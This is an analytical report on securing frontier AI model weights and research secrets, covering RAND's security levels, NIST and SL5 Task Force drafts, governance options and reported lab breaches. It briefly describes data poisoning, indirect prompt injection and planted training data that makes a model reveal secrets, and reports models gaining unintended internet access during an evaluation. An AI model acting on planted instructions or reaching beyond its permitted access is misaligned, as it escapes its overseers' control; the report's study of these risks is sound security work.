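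The important difference between the two documents is how they treat attackers. The NIST draft groups "malicious attackers, industrial espionage, and state-sponsored actors" together and doesn't specify which defences would stop each of them. An operator could follow all its recommendations and still not know whether the data centre could keep out a crime syndicate, let alone an intelligence agency.

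The draft also treats distillation and model extraction as the same attack. RAND separated them, and its experts thought extraction required a more capable attacker than distillation. Combining them makes it harder to decide which defence a company needs first.

The draft addresses the security problems of shared data centres, which RAND's benchmarks largely avoid. RAND's SL3 requires companies to keep weights on machines they don't share with other organisations, but Guo and Tomlinson expect several customers to share equipment, often in a data centre that belongs to someone else. The model's owner then has to protect the weights from the other customers and the operator, the customers want to keep their data private, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from any customer.

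Developers also increasingly train one model across several data centres. Microsoft, for example, connects distant sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. NIST warns that attackers can target such links. The links will also make it harder to isolate training as completely as RAND's SL5 requires.

Like the EU's drafters, Guo and Tomlinson extend the idea of an insider beyond people. They write that AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, have become "insiders" because they can act autonomously. The draft describes sandboxes as a common way to test agents and run their code safely, but does not include them in its recommendations.

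NIST's draft covers only the computing environment, though it discusses some supply chain and insider threats. NIST has left the rest to related work: the buildings, power and cooling, and the supply chain and staff involved in running the data centre. RAND would consider a data centre's security incomplete if it protected only the computers, because a thief could still bribe a technician or break in.

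Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres still lack established security standards and best practices. RAND's levels had been public for two years by then, but RAND had said they were not a complete standard. NIST plans to build on its overlay for high-performance computing, which adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to that use. Groups outside government have been drafting standards based directly on SL3 and SL5.

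### California and Britain

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". METR quotes this clause in its November 2025 template. The clause does not name RAND or a security level, but it could give the levels some legal weight if a standards body adopted them or the industry came to treat them as best practice, because developers would then have to describe how they use them.

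The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is less directly connected to RAND's work. This voluntary code is meant to help create a global standard with "baseline security requirements" for AI. Its introduction mentions data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. These are mainly ways to tamper with a model or misdirect it, which RAND's weights study did not grade.

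### RAND's four options for governing security

In 2025, a different RAND team studied what governments could do, which RAND's 2024 study had not covered. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Sella Nevo, who had led the 2024 study, advised them. Open Philanthropy helped fund the work, and RAND says its donors do not influence its findings.

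The team found that a successful regime needs four things: an organisation with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for companies that don't comply. When one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more security gaps remained.

By this test, the EU has a regulator, compulsory reports and fines, but its security requirement is weak because each company sets its own goal. The NIST draft may lead to detailed requirements, but private companies wouldn't have to follow them.

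Mitch and colleagues described four options for the United States. The table shows their own ratings of arrangements that did not yet exist for AI developers.

| Option | Why companies would comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Legal penalties | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Access to government customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
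| Industry certification | Reputation | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Market pressure | Low | Low | Low |

Government-enforced standards would need a new law from Congress and a new institute within the Commerce Department. A developer would register its model and assess its own security. The institute would assign the model to a risk tier, review the developer's security plan and inspect its sites. Government testers would also try to break in. A developer that failed could face penalties, public disclosure or an order to suspend operations.

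Mitch and colleagues consider this option the most capable of protecting models from states, which means at least SL4 on RAND's 2024 scale. It also responds to Anthropic's argument that one company achieves little by paying for SL4 while its competitors do not. A legal requirement would apply to every high-risk developer under US jurisdiction, so a careful company would have less reason to fear losing ground to a careless American rival, though it would still face pressure from developers abroad. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow innovation and especially hurt small firms.

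Under the second option, a developer would need security approval before selling to the federal government. The government would extend FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services, to AI developers. Independent assessors would check each company's security, and the government could withdraw approval. The requirements would have three tiers, based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm a failure could cause.

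Under this option, companies can avoid the rules by not selling to the government, and some may decide that federal contracts are not worth the cost if the requirements are too strict. The tiers may also be based on the wrong danger, because a government office might use a model only for routine documents, while someone who stole the weights could use the same model to plan cyberattacks.

Under the third option, an industry consortium would write the standards, commission outside audits and list certified companies in a public register. Joining would be voluntary, but members that broke the rules could lose their certificates. The companies would know which measures are practical, and might be more conscientious about following rules they had helped to write. But they would also have an incentive to keep the requirements easy enough for everyone to join, and thieves could turn to capable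 developers that had not joined.

Under the last option, the government would set no compulsory standard. It would work with companies on voluntary standards, share threat intelligence, and give them more access to its security testers and staff vetting. Mitch and colleagues rate the likely security as low because companies could still choose their own practices, and some would choose weak ones. The same help could also support a compulsory regime, especially one aimed at SL5.

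The researchers argue that the possibility of catastrophic harm may justify government rules and strict standards, while a more moderate view of the danger may justify certification or voluntary cooperation.

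## Attempts to turn the levels into working standards (2025 to 2026)

RAND defined each security level by the attackers it should stop, which inspectors cannot confirm by visiting a data centre. To enforce SL3 or SL5, a government would need a working standard that breaks this intended result down into controls inspectors can check, such as requiring two people to sign in every time someone enters a room, or servers to refuse unapproved programs. The controls need enough detail for two inspectors to reach the same verdict. For rules that the US government would enforce, Mitch and colleagues proposed combining requirements that prescribe measures with others that set goals, such as protection against states.

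Companies also need to know years in advance which controls SL5 requires. They can change a password rule in a week, but shielded rooms, new kinds of chip and thoroughly vetted staff take far longer. A company that waits until a model clearly needs SL5 may be unable to reach it in time.

Existing standards fill only part of the gap. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, compares several widely used standards, including ISO 27001 and NIST's SP 800-53, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It finds that the most common standards were not designed with AI training in mind.

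Many of the standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a network. But during training, enormous amounts of data pass between chips inside the building, through equipment where security software cannot inspect it. The standards also pay too little attention to checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that developers save so they can resume after a fault. A thief can use a checkpoint as a portable copy of the model. Even an operator who spots an intruder may hesitate to stop a training run, because lost computing time is expensive.

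FAI thinks the old standards work well for ordinary data centres, and that many of their controls still apply to AI data centres. But companies currently have to either treat an AI data centre as an ordinary one or make up their own controls, so outsiders have no consistent way to judge them. FAI recommends writing overlays that adapt a proven catalogue, such as SP 800-53, to AI training.

### The SL5 Task Force

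The SL5 Task Force has taken this approach to RAND's highest level. It began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. A small core team leads about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators, and a separate group of senior security figures advises on its direction.

The contributors who agreed to be named in its draft standard include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security; Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and Jason Kichen, head of security at the data centre company Fluidstack. They also include Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, both of whom RAND had consulted for its 2024 study. Thiergart and colleagues caution that the contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

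The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a target of three to six months. Under either target, companies would finish the slow work early so that SL5 is still an option when they need it, but they would not have to adopt it now.

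The urgency comes from the Task Force's main scenario, in which a company is close to fully automating its own AI research. A model that can do this may be worth more to the company for internal use than as a product, and a state would have strong reasons to steal it. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a special effort, companies will probably automate their research before they reach SL5.

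### From a goal to about 40 controls

The Task Force's draft, version 0.1, came out in March 2026 as an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls with blanks for each organisation to fill in. One control, for example, limits unescorted access to a facility to people with suitable clearance, but lets the organisation define "suitable". Thiergart and colleagues specify the highest of their own five grades of staff vetting, and require two people vetted to that grade to be present at all times. An inspector could check both rules against the door records.

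The draft treats about 40 controls in this way, concentrating on those that take years to prepare. Companies would add them to an existing set of requirements for classified US military systems. The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5, with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Unlike RAND's study, which focused on stolen weights, the draft also aims to prevent tampering, keep systems running and protect valuable research. Its authors expect later versions to deal more directly with misaligned models.

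The design has an outer network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system, though it can link several of the company's own sites. Inside this network are "weight enclaves", which hold the protected models and everything that needs direct access to their weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in the enclaves, and researchers can't write and run code interactively there.

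In this design, an AI model doing research would run in an enclave, where it might devise an experiment and write the code. The experiment would then run in a confined part of the outer network, where the rules on new code are looser. This lets research continue at a reasonable speed without exposing the weights to every untested program.

Nothing on the network is open to the public, so a company could not use it to sell access to a protected model. The draft covers only development and internal use, and so does not answer Thiergart's earlier question of whether a company could meet SL5 and still serve its users. This limit suits a company that uses its best model mainly for research, but one that depends on selling access to its best model would have to give up that income or protect the model less well.

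### Why the bandwidth limit may keep training in one place

Special hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. As in RAND's benchmarks, this should make theft impractically slow, even if every other defence fails. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within the limit, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. The protected model could also send only a general plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the enclave would carry it out.

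Training across several sites is much harder to fit within the limit. Each site processes part of the training data and calculates how to adjust the weights. The sites then have to combine their adjustments, typically many times during a training run. Because every weight needs its own adjustment, one full exchange can be as large as the model.

Under RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, a single exchange of training adjustments as large as the weights would take 20 years. The company can't simply exempt training from the limit, because a connection fast enough for the adjustments would also be fast enough for a thief to copy the weights.

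The draft therefore confines each enclave to a single building and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible. The one alternative they offer, which is speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) in which couriers carry the updates between sites once a day.

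This would be a serious restriction, since developers increasingly spread training over several data centres. The paper leaves open whether long-distance links could ever be safe from a capable state, even with several approved encryption devices in a row, and says that new evidence could change the requirement. It also lets each company set the speed limit according to the size of its model and the threats it expects. Until there is an agreed figure, an inspector can check that a limit exists but not whether it is low enough.

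### Rooms, staff and chips

All the equipment sits in rooms built to a suitable subset of the rules US intelligence agencies use for their most secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. The rooms have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through a small space between two locked doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

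Racks that process protected models need further shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The shielding is meant to stop spies from working out secrets from the signals that electronic equipment gives off. The paper leaves open whether every rack needs the full amount.

In the government's system, an outside authority approves such rooms. The draft gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, and lists as an open question whether self-certification would provide meaningful assurance. This is a large gap in a document meant to support audits, because the person certifying the room works for the company that wants to use it.

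The five vetting grades run from ordinary staff to the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the long form used for US security clearances. From the third grade up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those in the top two grades also go through interviews, and the company checks their answers with references. Custodians accept intensive monitoring and some restrictions after they leave.

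Under the draft for SL5, the company repeats its checks on custodians every 13 months. RAND's SL3 benchmark called for extensive screening of people with access to the weights every six months, so the draft is less demanding on this point, although constant monitoring may make up for it.

A private company can use only records it can legally access. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the strongest nation-states, and think companies may need access to government information or new legal powers. They also haven't decided how to screen foreign employees to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is practical in US states that restrict it, such as California and Illinois.

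Some of the chips the draft requires don't exist yet. The processors that run a protected model must keep their memory secret from the rest of the server, encrypt everything they send to one another and resist tampering by someone who opens them up. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips offer part of this protection, but they rely on a separate processor for some of it, and NVIDIA does not claim they withstand physical attacks.

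Approving programs one at a time may not be enough either. An attacker who controls the server might run several approved operations in an order that leaks the weights, even though each is harmless alone. To defend against this, the chip could accept only an approved sequence, or the company could combine operations into larger blocks and check each block as a whole. The second method doesn't require the chip maker's help but may be complicated to implement. Nobody knows whether either method will be practical for training and research.

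Chip makers have to build in such features before they send a design to the factory, so companies must demand them years ahead. The paper acknowledges that suitable chips may not arrive in time.

The draft is weakest on incoming data. A state might plant text or code that corrupts a model during training or makes it misbehave later. The draft would require companies to hold all outside data in a separate area, scan it, and have people review whatever the scanner flags. But no known scanner reliably catches such material from a sophisticated attacker, so the requirement is partly a commitment to fund research.

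The draft is already specific enough to guide an architect or a chip buyer, but it is much less useful to an auditor. About ten of its controls, mostly on suppliers, do little more than refer to existing NIST guidance. The Task Force has since moved on to testing. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team is building prototype mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies.

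### Nevo's proposal for a national effort

The draft leaves open how much companies can achieve without the government. In the 2025 proposal that IFP published, Sella Nevo had argued that they could not reach SL5 alone, for two reasons. First, a company suffers only part of the harm from a theft or hidden sabotage. If a foreign state plants a flaw in a model to exploit in a future war, for example, the flaw doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

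Nevo wanted the White House to coordinate a two- to three-year sprint across defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies. The work would cover software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared security services. For instance, the government might release protective chip technology it has so far kept to itself. It might also adjust employment law, as it already has for the nuclear industry, so that AI companies could vet staff more thoroughly. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with real zero-days, break-ins and deception, in operations that commercial testers can't fully imitate.

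The most expensive part is a new kind of data centre. Agencies would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model if a company discovered after training that it needed much stronger protection. Full-scale centres would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

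Like the Task Force, Nevo presented SL5 as an option to prepare, and argued that preparing it would not in itself slow AI development. The argument is more convincing for research and vetting procedures than for the data centres, because once the government has spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres, it will have a strong reason to make companies use them. Nevo was also the lead author of RAND's study, so the proposal isn't independent evidence that SL5 is the right target.

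### A standard for SL3

SL3 needs a checkable standard more urgently, because companies can reach it without new chips or government facilities. RAND has been working on one. NIST's agenda for its July workshop on AI data centre security (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre on the "RAND SL3 Standard". RAND does not appear to have published the text, so outsiders can't tell how the standard treats disputed points such as how many people may access the weights.

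A published SL3 standard could matter a great deal in Europe, because the final EU Code requires companies to guard against non-state outsiders and insiders but doesn't specify how capable those attackers are. Officials could compare each company's security goal with the level of protection defined by an agreed list of controls, even if the law didn't require companies to adopt those controls.

Aguirre spoke in the same session as Thiergart, who presented the SL5 overlay. NIST also scheduled a talk on its own framework for an AI data centre standard and another on the draft analysis by Guo and Tomlinson. On the second day, the Task Force's Luis Cosio presented "AI705", which adapts the intelligence agencies' building rules to AI data centres. The people writing the competing documents were therefore at least talking to NIST, the agency most likely to produce an official one.

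There was still no agreed way to test a company's defences. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance, and standards for realistic mock attacks came second in value for money. The ten most important tasks also included confidential computing and a tamper-proof device for storing weights, both of which RAND had recommended in 2024.

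Some of these recommendations would benefit the people who made them. Three of the paper's 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells mock attacks and audits to AI companies, and two of them co-founded it. Gekker and colleagues disclosed this and had independent reviewers look for bias. The finding that audits need improvement is also consistent with the Task Force's doubts about self-certification.

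### Protecting ideas as well as weights

The SL5 draft includes valuable research among the things to protect, but limiting how fast data can leave an enclave does little to protect it. RAND's suggested SL4 limit for a 2-terabyte model is roughly 3 kilobytes per second. At that rate, a 500-word description of how to train a better model could leave in about a second. An employee could also memorise the description.

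RAND's July 2026 study of "algorithmic insights" deals with this problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, some of whom pointed out that even the most important ideas can be very compact. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend.

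Such ideas can be worth more than a model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen model is useful immediately but soon falls behind newer ones, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But the thief needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method, or a buyer who has them.

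Weights are easier to protect than researchers' knowledge because a company can decide where to keep them. RAND bans them from laptops starting at SL2, which rules out many attacks. A company can't confine knowledge that its researchers need every day. It is in their code, messages, slides and notes, and they take it with them to conferences and later to other employers.

Of the study's 44 attack vectors, six are new and specific to ideas:

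- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation;
- learning them from former employees;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- watching or listening from inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- planting training data that makes a model collect or reveal secrets.

The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away by accident. They thought even amateurs (OC1) could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems. A company's own AI tools are another risk, because a coding assistant that can read all the company's code might reveal a secret project to an employee who isn't allowed to know about it.

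The study's main answer is compartmentalisation, dividing research into separate areas so that few people know all of it. If a state places a spy in the company, the spy should learn only one part. The separation becomes stricter at each of the five insight security levels (ISLs). The company also needs suitable protection for its weights, partly because they can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

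| Level | How the company divides its research | Examples of other new measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Private AI systems for internal tests; monitoring of important devices |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Encrypted devices; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names, access lists and separate secrecy agreements | No personal devices for AI research; software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff |
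| ISL4 | Encryption separates compartments, which share as little equipment as possible | Two people for access to the most sensitive ideas; false details planted to expose leaks; strict travel rules |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, and each has separate suppliers | Isolated buildings; no remote work on protected ideas; living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most organisations with valuable AI methods could reach ISL1 and ISL2 quickly. Researchers would begin to notice the restrictions at ISL3. At the top two levels, secrecy would change how an organisation works, and some measures might require government help.

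ISL5 would seriously hinder research because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Someone who knows how to solve a problem might never hear that another team has it. Managers would have to divide the work so that few people needed ideas from two compartments, which is hard to do before anyone knows which combinations will be useful. Limits on travel, publishing and remote work would also cut researchers off from colleagues elsewhere, and probably make the company a less attractive employer.

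The experts' backgrounds influenced which measures they would accept. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that soundproof rooms and defences against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most experts from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. Supporters and critics of strict secrecy generally agreed that it would be expensive and that weaker measures would not stop a state, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the disruption.

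Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to each company. They also take no position on which ideas companies should keep secret, because a method that improves medical reasoning may do more good if everyone has it, but one that makes weapons easier to build may not.

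## Whether the leading companies meet the levels, and what is argued from the answer (2026)

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). If they are right, both companies can keep out most criminals but can't count on keeping out an intelligence agency. Reuters said it could not independently verify the story, and neither company immediately replied to its request for comment.

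### How much the rating shows

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, went slightly further than the unnamed sources, telling the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said a company would need far more than that to protect itself against China. Anne Neuberger, whom RAND consulted for its 2024 study, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on security.

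Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which does limit what they can show. An outsider can read a company's policies, interview former staff, probe its internet-facing systems and study past incidents. One unguarded way in is enough to show that a company falls short of a level. Showing from outside that a company has reached a level is much harder, because the assessor can't count the people who can read the weights or check whether a second layer of defence would hold if the first failed. RAND may have missed defences that would raise Anthropic's rating, or weaknesses that would lower it.

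The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had found "pitiful" security at some of the top labs after meeting insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. Insiders know things that outsiders can't see, but those who agree to talk may be the most worried, which would bias their accounts.

Another outside assessment, the online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues from public facts alone. It assumes that a company's weights are at most as safe as the firms whose computers hold them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. The post interprets this to include teams at the companies that host Anthropic's weights, which Anthropic seemed unlikely to be able to stop. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, left a note on the post that its writer was "not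 quite sure what to make of". The post's conclusion depends on whether Anthropic meant its promise to cover its own suppliers, which an inspection of its servers wouldn't show.

Even an audit with full access would leave room for dispute. RAND defined each level by the attackers it should stop, so testing SL4 would require something like an OC4 operation, with 100 people, a year and $10 million. It would also require methods that a commercial tester can't legally use, such as extortion. Auditors therefore have to infer from a company's controls how a state would fare against them, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about that. Publishing the evidence would help thieves, but without it readers have to trust the auditor. The result would also go out of date quickly. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that it was tightening access to model weights, so a rating from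 before that change may no longer be accurate.

RAND's levels also apply to particular systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the reported level is a rating of the labs, not their models. A company could guard an unreleased model more closely than an older one, and a single rating doesn't show which copies the assessors had in mind.

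### What Anthropic said about itself

In its risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic describes its ASL-3 protections as covering cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. A security blogger recounts in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic also conceded no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

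The company and its critics therefore agree about state attackers, and the remaining dispute is about SL3. Here too, Anthropic's written policy roughly fits the reported rating, "just below SL3". RAND's SL3 should stop a senior researcher from stealing the weights, but Anthropic's standard does not cover that threat. The company could still have good defences against such a theft without promising them.

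Anthropic's statement about other developers is weaker evidence, since Anthropic can't inspect its rivals and benefits if nobody else does better. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, also puts frontier companies at broadly SL3. These judgements may rest partly on the same conversations and assessments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it said they consisted of more than 100 controls. The August report names ten, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and lists of approved programs. RAND's benchmarks contain similar measures at levels from SL2 to SL4, so the list doesn't correspond to any one level. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without revealing which six, so readers can't tell whether, for example, the limits on outgoing data cover every connection.

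Anthropic expects securing model weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as companies verify customers more strictly and make distillation more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an outside review of these reports. It had not requested one for this report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

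### What intruders have reached so far

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading AI company, and the intrusions that became known in 2026 reached things other than weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because state operations often stay secret and companies can miss things on their own systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, recalls that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

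According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. Meeting a higher RAND level for model weights would have done little to prevent this, because those levels don't cover research secrets. RAND later added levels for algorithmic insights, which do.

In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They could reach models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap the day it learned of it. The Next Web reports that the contractors did not get any weights or customer data.

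A higher security level would probably not have stopped the contractors, because they wanted to use the model, and people can use a model even when its weights are well secured. RAND's SL3 calls for checks on suppliers but reserves its strictest screening for people with access to the weights. About 50,000 people worked on Anthropic's feedback platforms, and the outside firms vetted them. Anthropic acknowledged that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those firms.

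*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a breach in the same month, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The two accounts may describe the same incident, but they differ on how the intruders got in.

In OpenAI's best-documented breach, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to combine a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's help forum with a weakness in the company's login system. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they took over several employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts and reached an internal code repository in under 72 hours. To prove they had access, they proposed a harmless change to the code, then stopped. According to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their report and later paid them $6,500.

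A higher security level might not have prevented this break-in, but it should have limited the damage. SL3's restricted interfaces and second approvals are meant to contain an attacker who already controls an employee's account, and SL4 would put the weights on a physically separate system. The researchers did not try to go further, so their success doesn't show whether OpenAI already had such barriers or whether they would have worked.

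Distillation is the hardest form of copying for the levels to prevent. The copier needs only the model's answers, which the developer sells, so even perfect security for the weights does not prevent distillation if the public can use the model. RAND considered defences specific to AI less reliable than most others. In September 2026 the United States warned about large-scale distillation by Chinese companies.

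Anthropic has tried to make those answers less useful for training. It counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make another model better at high-risk tasks. To prevent this, it summarises the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text the main model writes between actions. It then trains other models on the altered transcripts to measure how much they improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that these models gained clearly less in coding and hacking, while the results in biology were mixed. The defences covered only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

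### Whether AI has made weak attackers stronger

RAND's experts scored attackers in 2024, before AI could do much of the hacking. RAND distinguished attackers by their resources, and AI has since begun to replace several of these.

AI can reduce both the labour and the time an attack requires. Nguyen, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used Claude for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a campaign against about 30 targets. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face within hours. The Star's *OpenAI models pulled off hack in hours that usually takes weeks* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who thought a person would typically need a couple of weeks.

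AI may also reduce the advantage that states get from hoarding zero-days. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major browser and operating system, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. A group with such a model could have a stock of zero-days that once took a government to assemble.

None of these cases quite shows a weak group doing a strong group's work. The Chinese campaign was a state operation, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. The Hacktron breach comes closest. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that three people worked for under three days and spent less than $3,000 on AI. That is at most nine days of labour, which fits within RAND's OC2, where one person has several weeks and $10,000. But the three were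 specialists, and nobody knows how long they would have needed without Claude.

Restricting the best models may not keep this help from criminals for long. Fortune (2026) reports that research by the security firm AISLE suggests smaller, openly available models can find several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. Semafor describes open models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, as nearly as capable as the leading companies' products.

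The effect would differ greatly between kinds of attack. Of the 14 attack vectors that first become feasible at OC3, about five depend mainly on technical skill, such as finding flaws in code or encryption. Most of the others require someone to bribe an employee, tap a cable or get into a building. AI can help plan these, but it can't yet supply a trusted agent inside a company or decades of secret access to a supplier.

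RAND's method shows how the benchmarks would have to change if AI made attackers more capable. Its experts gave OC2 attackers the lowest score, 1, for obtaining zero-days at scale. If AI raised that score to 2, the defence against this attack would move from SL3 down to SL2. OC3 attackers already scored 2, which means a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success. If AI raised their score to 4, the same as OC4's, their chance would rise to 60 to 80 per cent, but the defence would stay at SL3 because RAND assigns each defence to the lowest level that needs it. The list of measures would be the same but would protect the company much less.

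A company can therefore fall below SL3 without changing anything. RAND defines OC3 attackers by their people, time and money, so SL3 still requires stopping them when their tools improve. A company that only follows RAND's 2024 list of security measures may no longer do that. Better tools also weaken Google DeepMind's case for level 2+, which assumes that the people most interested in misusing a model lack the skill to steal it.

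Defenders have the same tools. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues in *The Defender's Window* that AI could shift the economics of security in their favour by finding and fixing old flaws, writing much safer code and proving mathematically that software is secure. An open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic backed in August 2026 similarly argued for acting quickly, though its signatories expected AI-run attacks to become more numerous and complicated in the coming months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

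AI developers should benefit from this earlier than most companies, since they have the strongest models and can rewrite their own software. But a defender has to fix every serious flaw in time, including flaws in suppliers' products, and better code doesn't protect against a bribed engineer. If Brockman is right, human and physical attacks will make up a larger share of the danger.

### Calling in the state

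Many people conclude from the companies' weak security that the government should protect them. The argument is strongest when it concerns abilities that no company has. Governments know which foreign agencies are targeting whom, can investigate spies, and can test defences with methods that would be crimes for anyone else. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised government expertise (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

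Companies have begun to hire such expertise themselves. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former officers bring experience, but they no longer have their legal powers or access to most current intelligence.

Neuberger told the newspaper that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would also apply to a careful company's less careful rivals. Anthropic has also accepted the principle of outside authority. In June 2026 it suggested that frontier developers answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results of their safety tests (Anthropic, 2026).

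Government protection does not rule out theft, however. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community despite the vetting that AI companies would like to use. Government protection would also give officials influence over a technology they might want to use themselves. The risk of such influence is small when the government shares threat warnings, but considerable with Nevo's government-owned data centres.

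### Slowing down until the weights are safe

Others conclude that companies should not build much more dangerous models until they can protect them. Anthropic's own account of the problem supports this. If models improve faster than defences, a company that carries on at full speed will have more to protect each year and be less able to protect it. Security takes years to build, but a company can postpone a training run immediately. Hurrying also gains a company little lead if a rival can steal the result.

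Companies sometimes accept delays. OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra projects paused in August 2026 until they met its new security requirements. On the day of the Financial Times story, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had put off its next large training run until at least January 2027. Neither delay was a commitment to wait for SL4.

A pause on new models also wouldn't protect existing ones such as Mythos 5, if they are already worth stealing, although it would give security teams time to catch up. And a company that pauses alone may lose the lead to one with weaker security, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its earlier commitment.

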